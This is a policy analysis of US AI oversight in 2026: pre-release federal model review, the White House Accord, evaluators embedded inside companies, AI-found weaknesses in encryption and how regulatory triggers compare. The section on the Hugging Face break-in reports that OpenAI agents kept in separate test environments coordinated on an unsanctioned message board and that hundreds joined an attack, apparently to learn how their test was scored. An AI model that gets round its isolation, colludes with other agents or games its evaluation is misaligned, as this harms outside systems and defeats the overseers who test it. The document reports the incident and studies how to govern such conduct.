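The order lets developers approach the government while a model is still in development. But at a White House meeting on 4 August, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Late submission makes sense if the aim is to test what customers will use, since an early version may behave differently. It also means officials see a model after most of the training and in-house testing is over.

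Axios also reports that access to a model would be restricted and logged during the review. It is unclear whether the restriction would apply to the developer's employees, government employees or both. If it covers the developer's employees, it would limit in-house use, but only for the last month before release.

The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. This is an odd place for the perimeter, because a check before release matters more for an open model than for an equally capable closed one. Nobody can recall an open model after its release, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5. The exclusion does less harm while the best open models are weaker than the best closed ones.

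Export controls could in principle apply earlier than the framework, because American law also restricts "deemed exports", in which a foreigner inside the country receives controlled technology. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so such a licence requirement could limit who works with an unreleased model. But officials would first have to know that the model existed and was dangerous, and in June they acted three days after a public launch.

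### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their cyber abilities. A review at release can do little about harm like this, which happens earlier.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, although OpenAI had placed them in separate environments. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

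The harm occurred during testing, and the attack did not depend on OpenAI releasing anything. The White House had not yet finished its framework, but even a strict, finished one would have made no difference.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the testing. The state sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The state wants an injunction as well as penalties, so a victory could change how OpenAI runs later tests, although the case began four months after the attack.

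### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it.

The Accord calls for four layers of protection at each company: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The commitments include protection against AI gaining unintended access to computer systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026), which is close to what went wrong in July. Trump also plans a ten-person board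 to oversee AI safety.

In early December the White House added deadlines. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

The Accord extends further upstream than the June order because a safety team or an auditor could examine a model still in training, or the security of a test before it starts. It is entity-based, applying to the firms that signed. Its weakness is that the companies choose and pay the auditors, who will start work before the minimum standards exist. Basu describes the Accord as formal self-regulation, though it mentions possible future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

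### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to resident bank examiners, the government inspectors who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

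OpenAI followed a month later with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

| | Resident bank examiners | METR staff at Anthropic | Outside assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
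| Basis for access | Law | Anthropic's agreement | OpenAI's agreement |
| What they may see | What the supervisor needs | Roughly what an employee sees | What falls within the agreed scope |
| What they may publish | Very little, since most findings are confidential | Their own reports, with narrow redactions if Anthropic requires them | Their own reports, without confidential information and possibly after a delay |
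| Power to order changes | Yes, through their agency | None | None |

The comparison with bank examiners holds for timing, since embedded evaluators can also start work before a product is released. It is weaker on power, because a bank can't send its examiners away and their agency can order it to change its practices. METR's staff have no legal authority over Anthropic, which could presumably end the arrangement. However, they can tell the public what they find, which is an advantage over bank examiners.

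METR's investigation at OpenAI shows the value and the limits of access by consent. Its three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and concentrated on one week in July, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the opening of the report. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. Redaction therefore seems to have been a smaller problem than the short visit and narrow scope.

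A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, required by law for serious incidents if companies won't agree to it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

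Relying on companies' consent has allowed federal reviews to start without waiting for Congress. But the companies most willing to admit evaluators may not be the ones that most need evaluation, and a willing company could change its mind when an evaluator finds a problem that would cost it money. A legal right of access would matter most in those cases.

### Secrecy and legal authority

The White House has not published the framework. Companies outside the August meetings did not know what it contained, and it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration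 later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Some secrecy is reasonable because a published hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. These risks justify hiding the test questions but not the whole procedure. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether to expect a review.

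Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holds back one company's model while approving a competitor's. There is no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would have difficulty finding out. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute said in The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public also wouldn't know if companies were building or testing harmful capabilities.

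Protect Democracy also objects that the framework lacks legal authority. A truly voluntary programme needs little such authority, so the strength of the objection depends on whether companies can refuse to take part. The export controls did rest on existing law, but Rozenshtein complains that this law contains no coherent standard for when the government should shut down an AI model. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes the June order as part of a wider preference for executive discretion rather than ordinary rulemaking.

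In a statement in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported a statutory process for blocking unsafe deployments that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. Such a law would address the complaints about authority and much of the complaint about secrecy. But the restrictions would still come too late for an accident like the one in July unless the law also covered training and testing.

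### Delay

Sacks welcomed the 30-day limit because he thought companies could comply without delaying releases. That is plausible if the government tests a model while the developer finishes its own checks, but less so if officials want a model that is nearly ready for release. The developer may then have little work left to do during the review.

The total delay before public release can also exceed 30 days. The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the period ends when trusted partners receive the model, and that the public usually gets it later. If a developer gave a finished model to the government on 1 September and to its partners on 1 October, and the partners used it for a month, the public release would come at the start of November.

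The summer delays were shorter. Customers lost Anthropic's models for less than three weeks, and most OpenAI customers waited 12 days for GPT-5.6. The sudden withdrawal probably did more damage than the wait for GPT-5.6, because businesses had already begun to use Fable 5. RANE warns that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Two short interruptions are not enough to show this effect, though repeated or unpredictable ones might.

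Delaying a release is easier to justify if the review finds problems that the developer missed, but the results are secret, so outsiders can't tell how often that happens. Giving evaluators earlier access could shorten the delay. An evaluator who had followed a model since training would have less to learn in the final month, and could warn the developer about a serious problem early enough to fix it without postponing the release.

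## AI-discovered weaknesses in encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much internet encryption depends on calculations that are easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, impractically slow to reverse. Nobody has proved that they must be slow to reverse, but cryptographers trust them because decades of attempts to find a shortcut have failed. During testing in 2026, unreleased AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of this encryption. They found them before the voluntary federal review of new models normally starts.

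### What the companies and governments have confirmed

The fullest public account is a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published on 5 December. Researchers at the two companies found the weaknesses separately, "in recent months", and promptly told the US government. The companies say the weaknesses have always existed, are not an immediate threat to the public, and do not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

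On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had already publicly told operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum encryption faster. It told them to list where they use vulnerable encryption, decide what to replace first and plan for new hardware where an update is impossible. Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the detailed guidance mainly addresses those systems and their contractors. Hospitals and banks can follow it, but it does not bind them.

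In a separate statement that day, the NSA and two other federal cyber offices said that American AI companies had disclosed the discoveries, and that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the faster transition. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report by The Register that British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery.

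None of these official statements identifies the affected encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods or exact discovery dates. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. They plan to move their systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

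### What unnamed sources have added

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), neither the companies nor the agency had publicly confirmed or denied the request.

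In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (Axios, 6 December), VandeHei (2026) dates the private talks to the summer. He reports that Google was also involved, to a lesser extent, and that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. He says it is unclear whether all of them had paused.

A Reuters report from the same day, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), was more definite. It cited two sources who said that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work nearly stopped in November, and one source said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

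The joint statement of 5 December neither announced nor denied a pause. In it, the two companies defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities, arguing that early discoveries give defenders time to act. That doesn't rule out a pause, because a company could stop developing an attack while still testing what each new model can do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to confirming the NSA's role on the record. He told a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do such sensitive work and who sees the results.

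The NSA therefore probably made the request, and at least some work probably stopped. It is less certain how much stopped. The news organisations may also have relied on some of the same sources.

### Why the discovery itself is the hazard

Encryption is the purest upstream case, because the hazard is knowledge and can be complete before there is any product, sale, release or filing. Anyone who knows a shortcut through encryption can use it with enough computing power, without a laboratory or supplier. By contrast, the poison that the pesticide company abandoned could hurt nobody until someone made it, and a protein designed on a computer is harmless until someone makes the DNA.

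Computing power may be a partial chokepoint for now. If VandeHei's sources are right that an attack would take a great deal of it, the attacker would need a large data centre, and a cloud company might notice. A more efficient version of the method could remove that obstacle.

A company can keep a discarded poison secret without harming the public, but people can't replace weak encryption unless someone warns them. Rivals who hear the warning also learn that there is something to find. Anthropic, OpenAI and the government compromised by confirming that the weaknesses exist and recommending replacements, without revealing the method.

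The warning is urgent even without an immediate threat, because spies can record scrambled messages today and read them later. The NSA says adversaries are already doing so. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test, under which data is at risk if:

years it must stay secret + years needed to replace the encryption > years until an attack is practical

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 15 years and needs five years to replace its encryption. If an attack becomes practical in 12 years, the test gives 15 + 5 > 12. A record sent just before the replacement must stay secret until year 20, but a spy who copied it could read it from year 12, eight years too soon. An AI discovery can make the attack practical even earlier. The hospital can only respond by replacing its encryption faster, and even an instant replacement would not protect messages that spies have already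 copied.

### Whether anyone had to report the weaknesses

The NSA wrote that AI companies had engaged with the government to "responsibly disclose" their discoveries, the usual term for voluntarily warning the people who can fix a flaw. Neither the companies nor the government has cited a law that required disclosure, and it is hard to find one that clearly did.

- Classification rules cover information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. A company's own research doesn't become secret just because it is dangerous.
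- The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government keep an invention secret, but generally after someone has applied for a patent.
- Export controls restrict the sharing of some technical information with foreigners, but they don't require anyone to report a discovery.
- California's law on large AI developers probably did not apply, given its narrow definition of catastrophic risk.

A government contract could have created a duty to report, but neither side has mentioned one.

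An outsider would have had even less reason to contact the NSA. Suppose a doctoral student finds the same weakness with a model that anyone can download. Unless her funding restricts publication, she could probably post the whole method online the same day. Professional custom would discourage her, because security researchers usually warn the maker of a faulty product and wait, often for 90 days, before they publish. But that custom works best when one company can fix the flaw. A weakness in shared mathematics could affect thousands of products, whose makers would need years to replace the encryption.

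She also wouldn't have known that the NSA wanted such work to stop, because it asked the companies privately. A small AI company would have been in the same position.

China's rules apply closer to the moment of discovery. Since 2021, makers of network products there have had to report security flaws to the government within two days of learning of them. The rules also restrict researchers from publishing a flaw before a fix is ready and from giving the details to most foreign organisations. It is less clear how they would apply to a weakness in mathematics rather than in a particular product. The rules also give the Chinese government early knowledge of flaws that its own hackers could use.

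### Earlier attempts to control cryptographic research

American officials have tried several times to control cryptographic knowledge. In the 1970s, IBM researchers designing an encryption standard discovered a powerful new way to attack ciphers, and IBM kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. It stayed secret for about 16 years, until two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published the same method in 1990. IBM had strengthened its own cipher against the attack, but designers elsewhere didn't know they needed to do the same.

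Voluntary secrecy became harder to arrange once universities took up cryptography. In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional society that its members might break arms export law by presenting papers on the subject. Martin Hellman of Stanford University presented his group's work anyway, and nobody prosecuted him. The following year the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, had sought to patent, but it withdrew the order after protests.

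Some officials wanted a rule like the one for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information on how to design such weapons is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, argued for comparable authority over cryptography. But the nuclear rule itself ran into difficulty in 1979, when the government sued to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The courts never finally decided whether the government can keep privately developed ideas secret in this way.

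Congress did not extend the "born secret" rule to cryptography. In 1981, a group of academics and officials agreed on a voluntary system in which researchers could send papers to the NSA before publication. Some did, but the practice faded.

The government's last major attempt to control encryption focused on exports. For much of the 1990s, companies generally needed a licence to export strong encryption, and the versions they could sell freely abroad often used keys of only 40 bits, which allow about 1.1 trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher tried enough of them to break one such message in eight days, using his institution's spare computing power. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and judges ruled in his favour on free speech grounds. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, before an appeals court had finished reconsidering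 the case.

The export controls also left a weakness behind. Many websites kept supporting the weak encryption of the 40-bit era long after they needed it, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick some modern browsers and websites into using it.

These failures don't prove that a new attempt would fail. A mathematician working on encryption in 1977 needed little more than paper, but in 2026 only a few companies have the most capable models, and the government can reach them with a few telephone calls. The government will keep this advantage only as long as other developers remain behind.

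### The measures under consideration

The NSA has sent AI companies proposals for what should follow the pause, according to Geo News. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows.

| Measure | Whom it covers | What it constrains | Type |
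|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, then a small team (reported request) | AI companies the NSA chose | Cryptography research | Entity-based trigger, activity-based constraint |
| Security clearances (proposal) | People in the AI industry | Sensitive cryptography work | Entity-based trigger, activity-based constraint |
| First look at significant findings (proposal) | Unclear | What a discoverer does with AI-backed code-breaking results | Activity-based constraint, trigger unclear |
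| Limits on commercial users (proposal) | Customers of AI companies | Using AI to find weaknesses in encryption | Activity-based, and specifically use-based |
| Reviews of unreleased models (reported practice) | Apparently a few leading developers | The release of each model | Entity-based trigger in practice, activity-based constraint |

Most of these measures seem to constrain one activity only at certain firms. A cryptographer who left a covered company for a university might be able to continue the same research there.

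The government generally grants security clearances only to citizens, and American AI companies employ many foreign experts. A clearance requirement would force the companies to seek exemptions or keep those experts away from important work. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own research if the government classified it. Cleared staff might be less likely to leak a method, but clearances wouldn't prevent someone from stealing it from a badly secured computer.

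A first look would burden research least, since it would require a report, not permission. It would also address the gap in the law most directly. However, the NSA would learn of weaknesses it could exploit for spying before the people who depend on the encryption knew about them. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that the government's existing process for weighing secrecy against safety already favours secrecy. A duty to report to a civilian agency as well, with a deadline for warning the public, would reduce this problem.

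The reported model reviews extend beyond cryptography. According to VandeHei, the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", which he compares to a secret regulatory regime. If so, there is more evidence than the two cases from the summer for the argument that the United States has a licensing system in practice. But VandeHei doesn't identify the models or explain why officials objected to them, so it is hard to know how many of these cases are new.

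### Whether slowing the research would help

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants researchers to disclose weaknesses carefully but not to slow down. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that testing encryption strengthens it, so a pause would leave people with less reason to trust it. She also argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) adds that she sees the findings as a reason to build systems that can change their encryption easily, not as a sign that current encryption is failing.

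Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement. Christopher Soghoian put it more bluntly to Reuters: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He expects foreign AI companies to do whatever research American ones cannot.

VandeHei says some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption, and points out that the AI companies are responsible for their own security. The fear is plausible because an unfinished attack on encryption would be among the most valuable things a spy could take from an AI company, and it might fit in a short document.

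The disagreement is largely about how soon a rival would find the same weaknesses without stealing them. A pause that prevented a theft could protect a great deal if China needed ten years to find them and the world could replace its encryption in five. It would protect very little, and would deprive defenders of information, if China needed only six months. The evidence points towards the shorter period. Two American companies made their discoveries separately within months of each other, and one of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. On that estimate, the nearly two months that Anthropic has reportedly lost would be about two-thirds of its lead, if Chinese developers kept working on cryptography throughout. However, a model's general ability may be a poor guide to its code-breaking ability, and companies with more computing power may have found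 the weaknesses more easily.

Pausing the search for new weaknesses mostly hurts defenders, who would learn later which systems to replace. The case for a pause is much stronger for research that turns a known weakness into a fast attack requiring few resources. That work is more dangerous because thieves would most want the result. Even so, defenders need a rough estimate of the resources an attack would take to know how quickly to act, and a small team with tight security could produce that estimate without building the attack.

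Secrecy has already caused harm. The price of bitcoin, which depends on encryption, fell sharply after the announcement of 2 December. Soghoian writes that the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret, so everyone else must rely on rumours. He worries that frightened organisations will replace their encryption too hastily and cause failures in important systems. He wants the government to brief more cryptographers and let them speak, and to have NIST, the civilian standards agency, speak publicly on its behalf instead of the NSA. Officials would then have to decide how much experts can explain without helping attackers.

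## Comparing entity, activity and capability triggers

A rule can apply to people or companies because of who they are, what they do or what their AI models can do. The eight cases include all three kinds of trigger, and each leaves part of the hazard outside the regulatory perimeter.

| Case | Where the hazard arises | Decision point | Trigger | What stays outside | Attempts to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
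| Bank rules | Risky lending with borrowed money | None, because supervision is continuous | Being a bank | Lending by nonbanks | Designating single firms; reports on loans to nonbanks |
| US drug regulation | The discovery laboratory | Application to test or sell a drug | Planning human trials or a sale | Abandoned compounds | Very little |
| Chemical weapons law | Design of a toxic molecule | Declaration of a facility, or prosecution | A listed chemical, or a prohibited purpose | New molecules in a file, if nobody can prove a purpose | Recommendations to the OPCW |
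| DNA screening | Design of a protein | The DNA order | The buyer's federal funding | Privately funded buyers; older synthesizers | Bills covering every supplier |
| EU AI Act | Research and in-house use | Placing on the market or putting into service | Intended use, or a general-purpose model | Specialised scientific models; perhaps in-house models | A code that applies during development |
| State AI laws | Training and in-house use | Release, though some duties start earlier | Training compute and revenue | Small biology companies | Summaries of in-house risks; audits in Illinois |
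| Federal model review | Training and testing | Shortly before release | Cyber capability | Accidents in testing; open models | The White House Accord; evaluators inside companies |
| Encryption findings | The discovery itself | None | No clear legal trigger | Anyone the NSA did not ask | Voluntary disclosure; a reported pause |

Researchers have measured migration only in banking. In the other seven cases, most of what stays outside was never inside.

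### Conditions for regulating an activity on its own

Borio and colleagues prefer an activity-based rule when two conditions hold. The activity must be able to fail and cause wider damage even if the firms that carry it out stay healthy, and a regulator must be able to constrain it effectively without looking at the rest of the firm. If the danger comes from a combination of activities, they prefer an entity-based rule. Banks are the usual example, because bad mortgages threaten a bank's depositors only if the bank has too little capital to absorb the losses.

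These conditions concern financial stability, so they apply only loosely to laboratories. Generating toxic molecules seems to meet the first condition, since a list of poisons is dangerous even if the company that owns it is profitable and well run. It does not meet the second, because people can do this in private and the list does not show what they intend.

Protein design is similarly hard to regulate as an activity, but the next step, ordering DNA, is easier. A supplier can check an order if it knows the sequence and the customer, whatever else the customer's employer does. A legislature that cannot constrain a dangerous activity may therefore be able to constrain an adjacent one.

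Cryptographic research meets the first condition most clearly of the three, because the discovery itself is the hazard. It fails the second partly because the same work shows defenders which encryption to replace, so a rule on the research would constrain defensive uses as well as harmful ones.

Theft complicates the first condition. If the likely route to harm is a stolen file, the danger depends on a firm's physical security, networks and staff, which a rule on molecule generation would not cover. Such a rule would also miss risks that come from a developer's models in combination, which are part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating the firm. In *Big tech regulation* (2022), BIS researchers Ehrentraud, Lloyd Evans and colleagues make a similar argument about large technology companies that offer payments and loans. They argue that rules on each licensed subsidiary miss risks that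 arise because the financial and non-financial businesses share data and computer systems.

A firm's size matters less for these hazards than in finance. Borio and colleagues think that rules against system-wide risk should be stricter for firms with a larger share of an activity. But a recipe for a nerve agent is about as dangerous at a ten-person company as at one with $20 billion of revenue, and the small company may guard it less well.

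### What a regulator can observe

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for legislators, recommends asking whether anyone can observe compliance. An agency can easily tell whether a company has submitted a model for review. Checking whether the company's internal safety practices match its public promises is harder and may require audits or whistleblowers.

Training a very large model is fairly visible. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations would take 30,000 chips about 96 days, and would require a data centre and a lot of electricity. Training a specialised model with 10^23 operations could be done in the same time with only 30 chips, and a university might own or rent that many without attracting attention.

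Using a finished model is even harder to observe. In 2022, researchers generated 40,000 toxic molecules within hours, and someone who has downloaded a suitable model can work without an internet connection. A ban on generating such molecules would mostly constrain people willing to obey it. Heavier penalties would not help much because, as Curl and Rozenshtein note, the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity.

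Cryptographic research is an intermediate case. A mathematician can work on paper, but the 2026 discoveries came from unreleased models at a few companies, whose employees and computer logs a regulator could in principle examine. This would be supervision of the companies, so it would not reveal the same research done elsewhere.

### Leakage when the hazard changes

Leakage, as defined for bank lending, counts a pound of lending as equally dangerous on both sides of the perimeter. A small change to the calculation removes that assumption. Let L be the share of the curtailed activity that moves outside, and let m be the hazard of each unit outside divided by its hazard inside. Then:

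change in total hazard = hazard of the curtailed activity × (L × m − 1)

Total hazard falls only when L × m is below 1. For example, if L is one third, roughly the leakage that Aiyar and colleagues estimated for British bank lending, the break-even value of m is 3.

| Hazard outside relative to inside (m) | Hazard removed inside | Hazard added outside | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 33 | −67 |
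| 2 | 100 | 67 | −33 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 6 | 100 | 200 | +100 |

For American leveraged loans, m may have been close to 1, since researchers did not find that nonbanks had laxer lending policies than banks. This estimate excludes the risk that returned to banks when nonbanks borrowed from them. For DNA orders, m could be far above 3, because would-be attackers are the customers most likely to move.

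Both numbers depend on how easily new firms can enter a market. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that when entry is easy, rules that bind only existing firms may shift activity to "less scrupulous providers". Few companies can afford to train the largest general-purpose models, which should keep L low for now. Small biological models are much cheaper to train, so L and m could both be high for a strict rule on their best-known developers.

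The formula leaves out activity that stays inside the perimeter and becomes safer. Suppose the rule in the last row of the table also covers activity with another 900 units of hazard and cuts that hazard by 20 per cent. That removes 180 units, so total hazard falls by 80 even though migration adds 100. This could matter for DNA screening, where most customers will probably stay with suppliers that check their orders.

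The formula also leaves out the loss of information. A supervisor who can no longer see an activity may be slower to notice a growing danger, and will find it harder to estimate m. The formula does not count the benefits of activity that stops, either. In the example, two thirds of the curtailed activity stops rather than moving elsewhere, and some of it may have been useful research.

The calculation also omits coverage gaps, which is a more basic problem. FDA approval does not cause a company to move its abandoned compounds, so they add nothing to L. A rule can have no leakage and still fail to cover the largest hazard. The calculation can help regulators decide whether to tighten an existing rule, but it cannot show where the perimeter should have been.

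### How a rule on downstream firms can backfire

Firms can also respond to a rule by changing how they divide the work of making a product safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a weak rule that applies only to downstream firms can make the final product less safe than it would be with no rule.

Their model has a developer, who builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist, who adapts it for a particular use. The developer moves first and chooses how much safety to build in. The specialist can then add more. The two share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the finished product, and each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds. In the simplest version, with an equal split of revenue:

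developer's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety the developer adds)²

specialist's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety the specialist adds)²

Without a rule, each firm adds 0.25 to the product's safety, because adding more would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue. Final safety is therefore 0.5. If a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety of at least 0.49, the specialist must make up any shortfall or leave the market, so the developer can add nothing and let the specialist provide all the required safety.

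| | No rule | Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only | Minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety the developer adds | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Developer's profit | 0.1875 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.0049 | 0.25 |

Both sets of minimums come from Laufer and colleagues. In their examples the firms bargain over the split, which is held equal here for simplicity. The fall from 0.5 to 0.49 is tiny, but with an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, and one of 0.38 makes it 24 per cent less safe.

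A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire in this way. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms receive part of the revenue, there is always some minimum below that level that backfires. The range of harmful minimums widens as the developer's share grows.

The last column of the table shows that rules on both firms can make the product safer and both firms richer. Each firm would gain if the other added more safety, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so. Minimum safety requirements for both firms make that promise binding. This may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

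Laufer gives a less mathematical version in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* If restaurants must inspect every ingredient but their suppliers have no duties, the suppliers may relax their own checks. He adds that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

The simple version of the model assumes that safety is a single number, that the regulator can measure it, and that a later firm can add whatever safety an earlier one left out. These assumptions limit how far the model applies to upstream hazards. A hospital software company can add human review to compensate for an unreliable language model, but it cannot recover a dangerous file that a thief has already taken from the developer.

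The model also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. That is plausible when they bear the risk, but few would pay extra to protect strangers from a compound the developer abandoned. Without a rule, firms might then provide almost no protection, so nearly any minimum standard would exceed what they would otherwise provide. The concern that a minimum standard could backfire is therefore more serious for ordinary product safety than for poisons, pathogens or code-breaking.

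### The bluntness of upstream rules

Curl and Rozenshtein warn that a rule tends to be blunter the further upstream it applies. This weighs against extending rules to the developer, even though doing so seems sensible if rules on downstream firms can backfire. A model that can write an honest advertisement can also write a phishing email, and detailed knowledge of viruses can help a terrorist as well as a vaccine researcher. Someone who sees only the model cannot tell which use will follow, while a company that serves the customer usually knows more about the intended use.

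As an invented example, suppose 10,000 scientists use a protein design tool, and a new licence takes each of them two days of paperwork, or 20,000 working days in total. If DNA suppliers instead question 1 per cent of those scientists about their orders, for half a day each, the total is 50 days. The suppliers' check is also better informed, because they can ask what a particular piece of DNA is for.

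The later check is better only if the hazard has to pass through it. An attack on encryption needs no supplier of physical materials, and a stolen recipe for a nerve agent may need only ordinary ingredients. Downstream checks also require someone to monitor a large number of uses, and Curl and Rozenshtein point out that the firms responsible may lack the resources or the motive to do so.

The bluntness objection applies mainly to upstream rules that restrict research. A duty to store dangerous results securely interferes with research much less than a requirement to get permission before looking for them. The storage duty also does not depend on knowing what a future customer will do. Regulators could combine upstream duties of this kind with downstream rules on particular uses, which would address the bluntness objection and much of the problem in the backfiring model.

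Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that regulation start with the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, although they admit that people will often disagree about who that is. Laufer objects to looking for a single best-placed firm, because a rule on one firm changes what the others do. He seems right about products that several firms make safe together. But only the laboratory knows that an abandoned poison exists, so nobody else can share the work of preventing harm.

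Curl and Rozenshtein also recommend strengthening defences where possible instead of restricting what attackers can do. For example, replacing vulnerable encryption protects people no matter who finds the weakness, without restricting research. But defences against many chemical and biological hazards are slower or less complete.

### Capability triggers

A capability trigger could avoid some of these problems because it would track danger more closely than the usual proxies. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations per training run. These included models that advanced the frontier, and many took far fewer operations.

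All three state laws on large AI developers use 10^26 operations of training compute as their threshold. Anthropic may still be covered because of a single larger model or later fine-tuning, but a new company could perhaps build an equally capable model without being covered.

Legislators who want a capability trigger must decide which abilities count. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, which are meant to identify dangerous systems before they become superintelligent. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Any early warning sign has this problem to some extent, because a sign that appears earlier is likely to be shared by a larger number of harmless systems.

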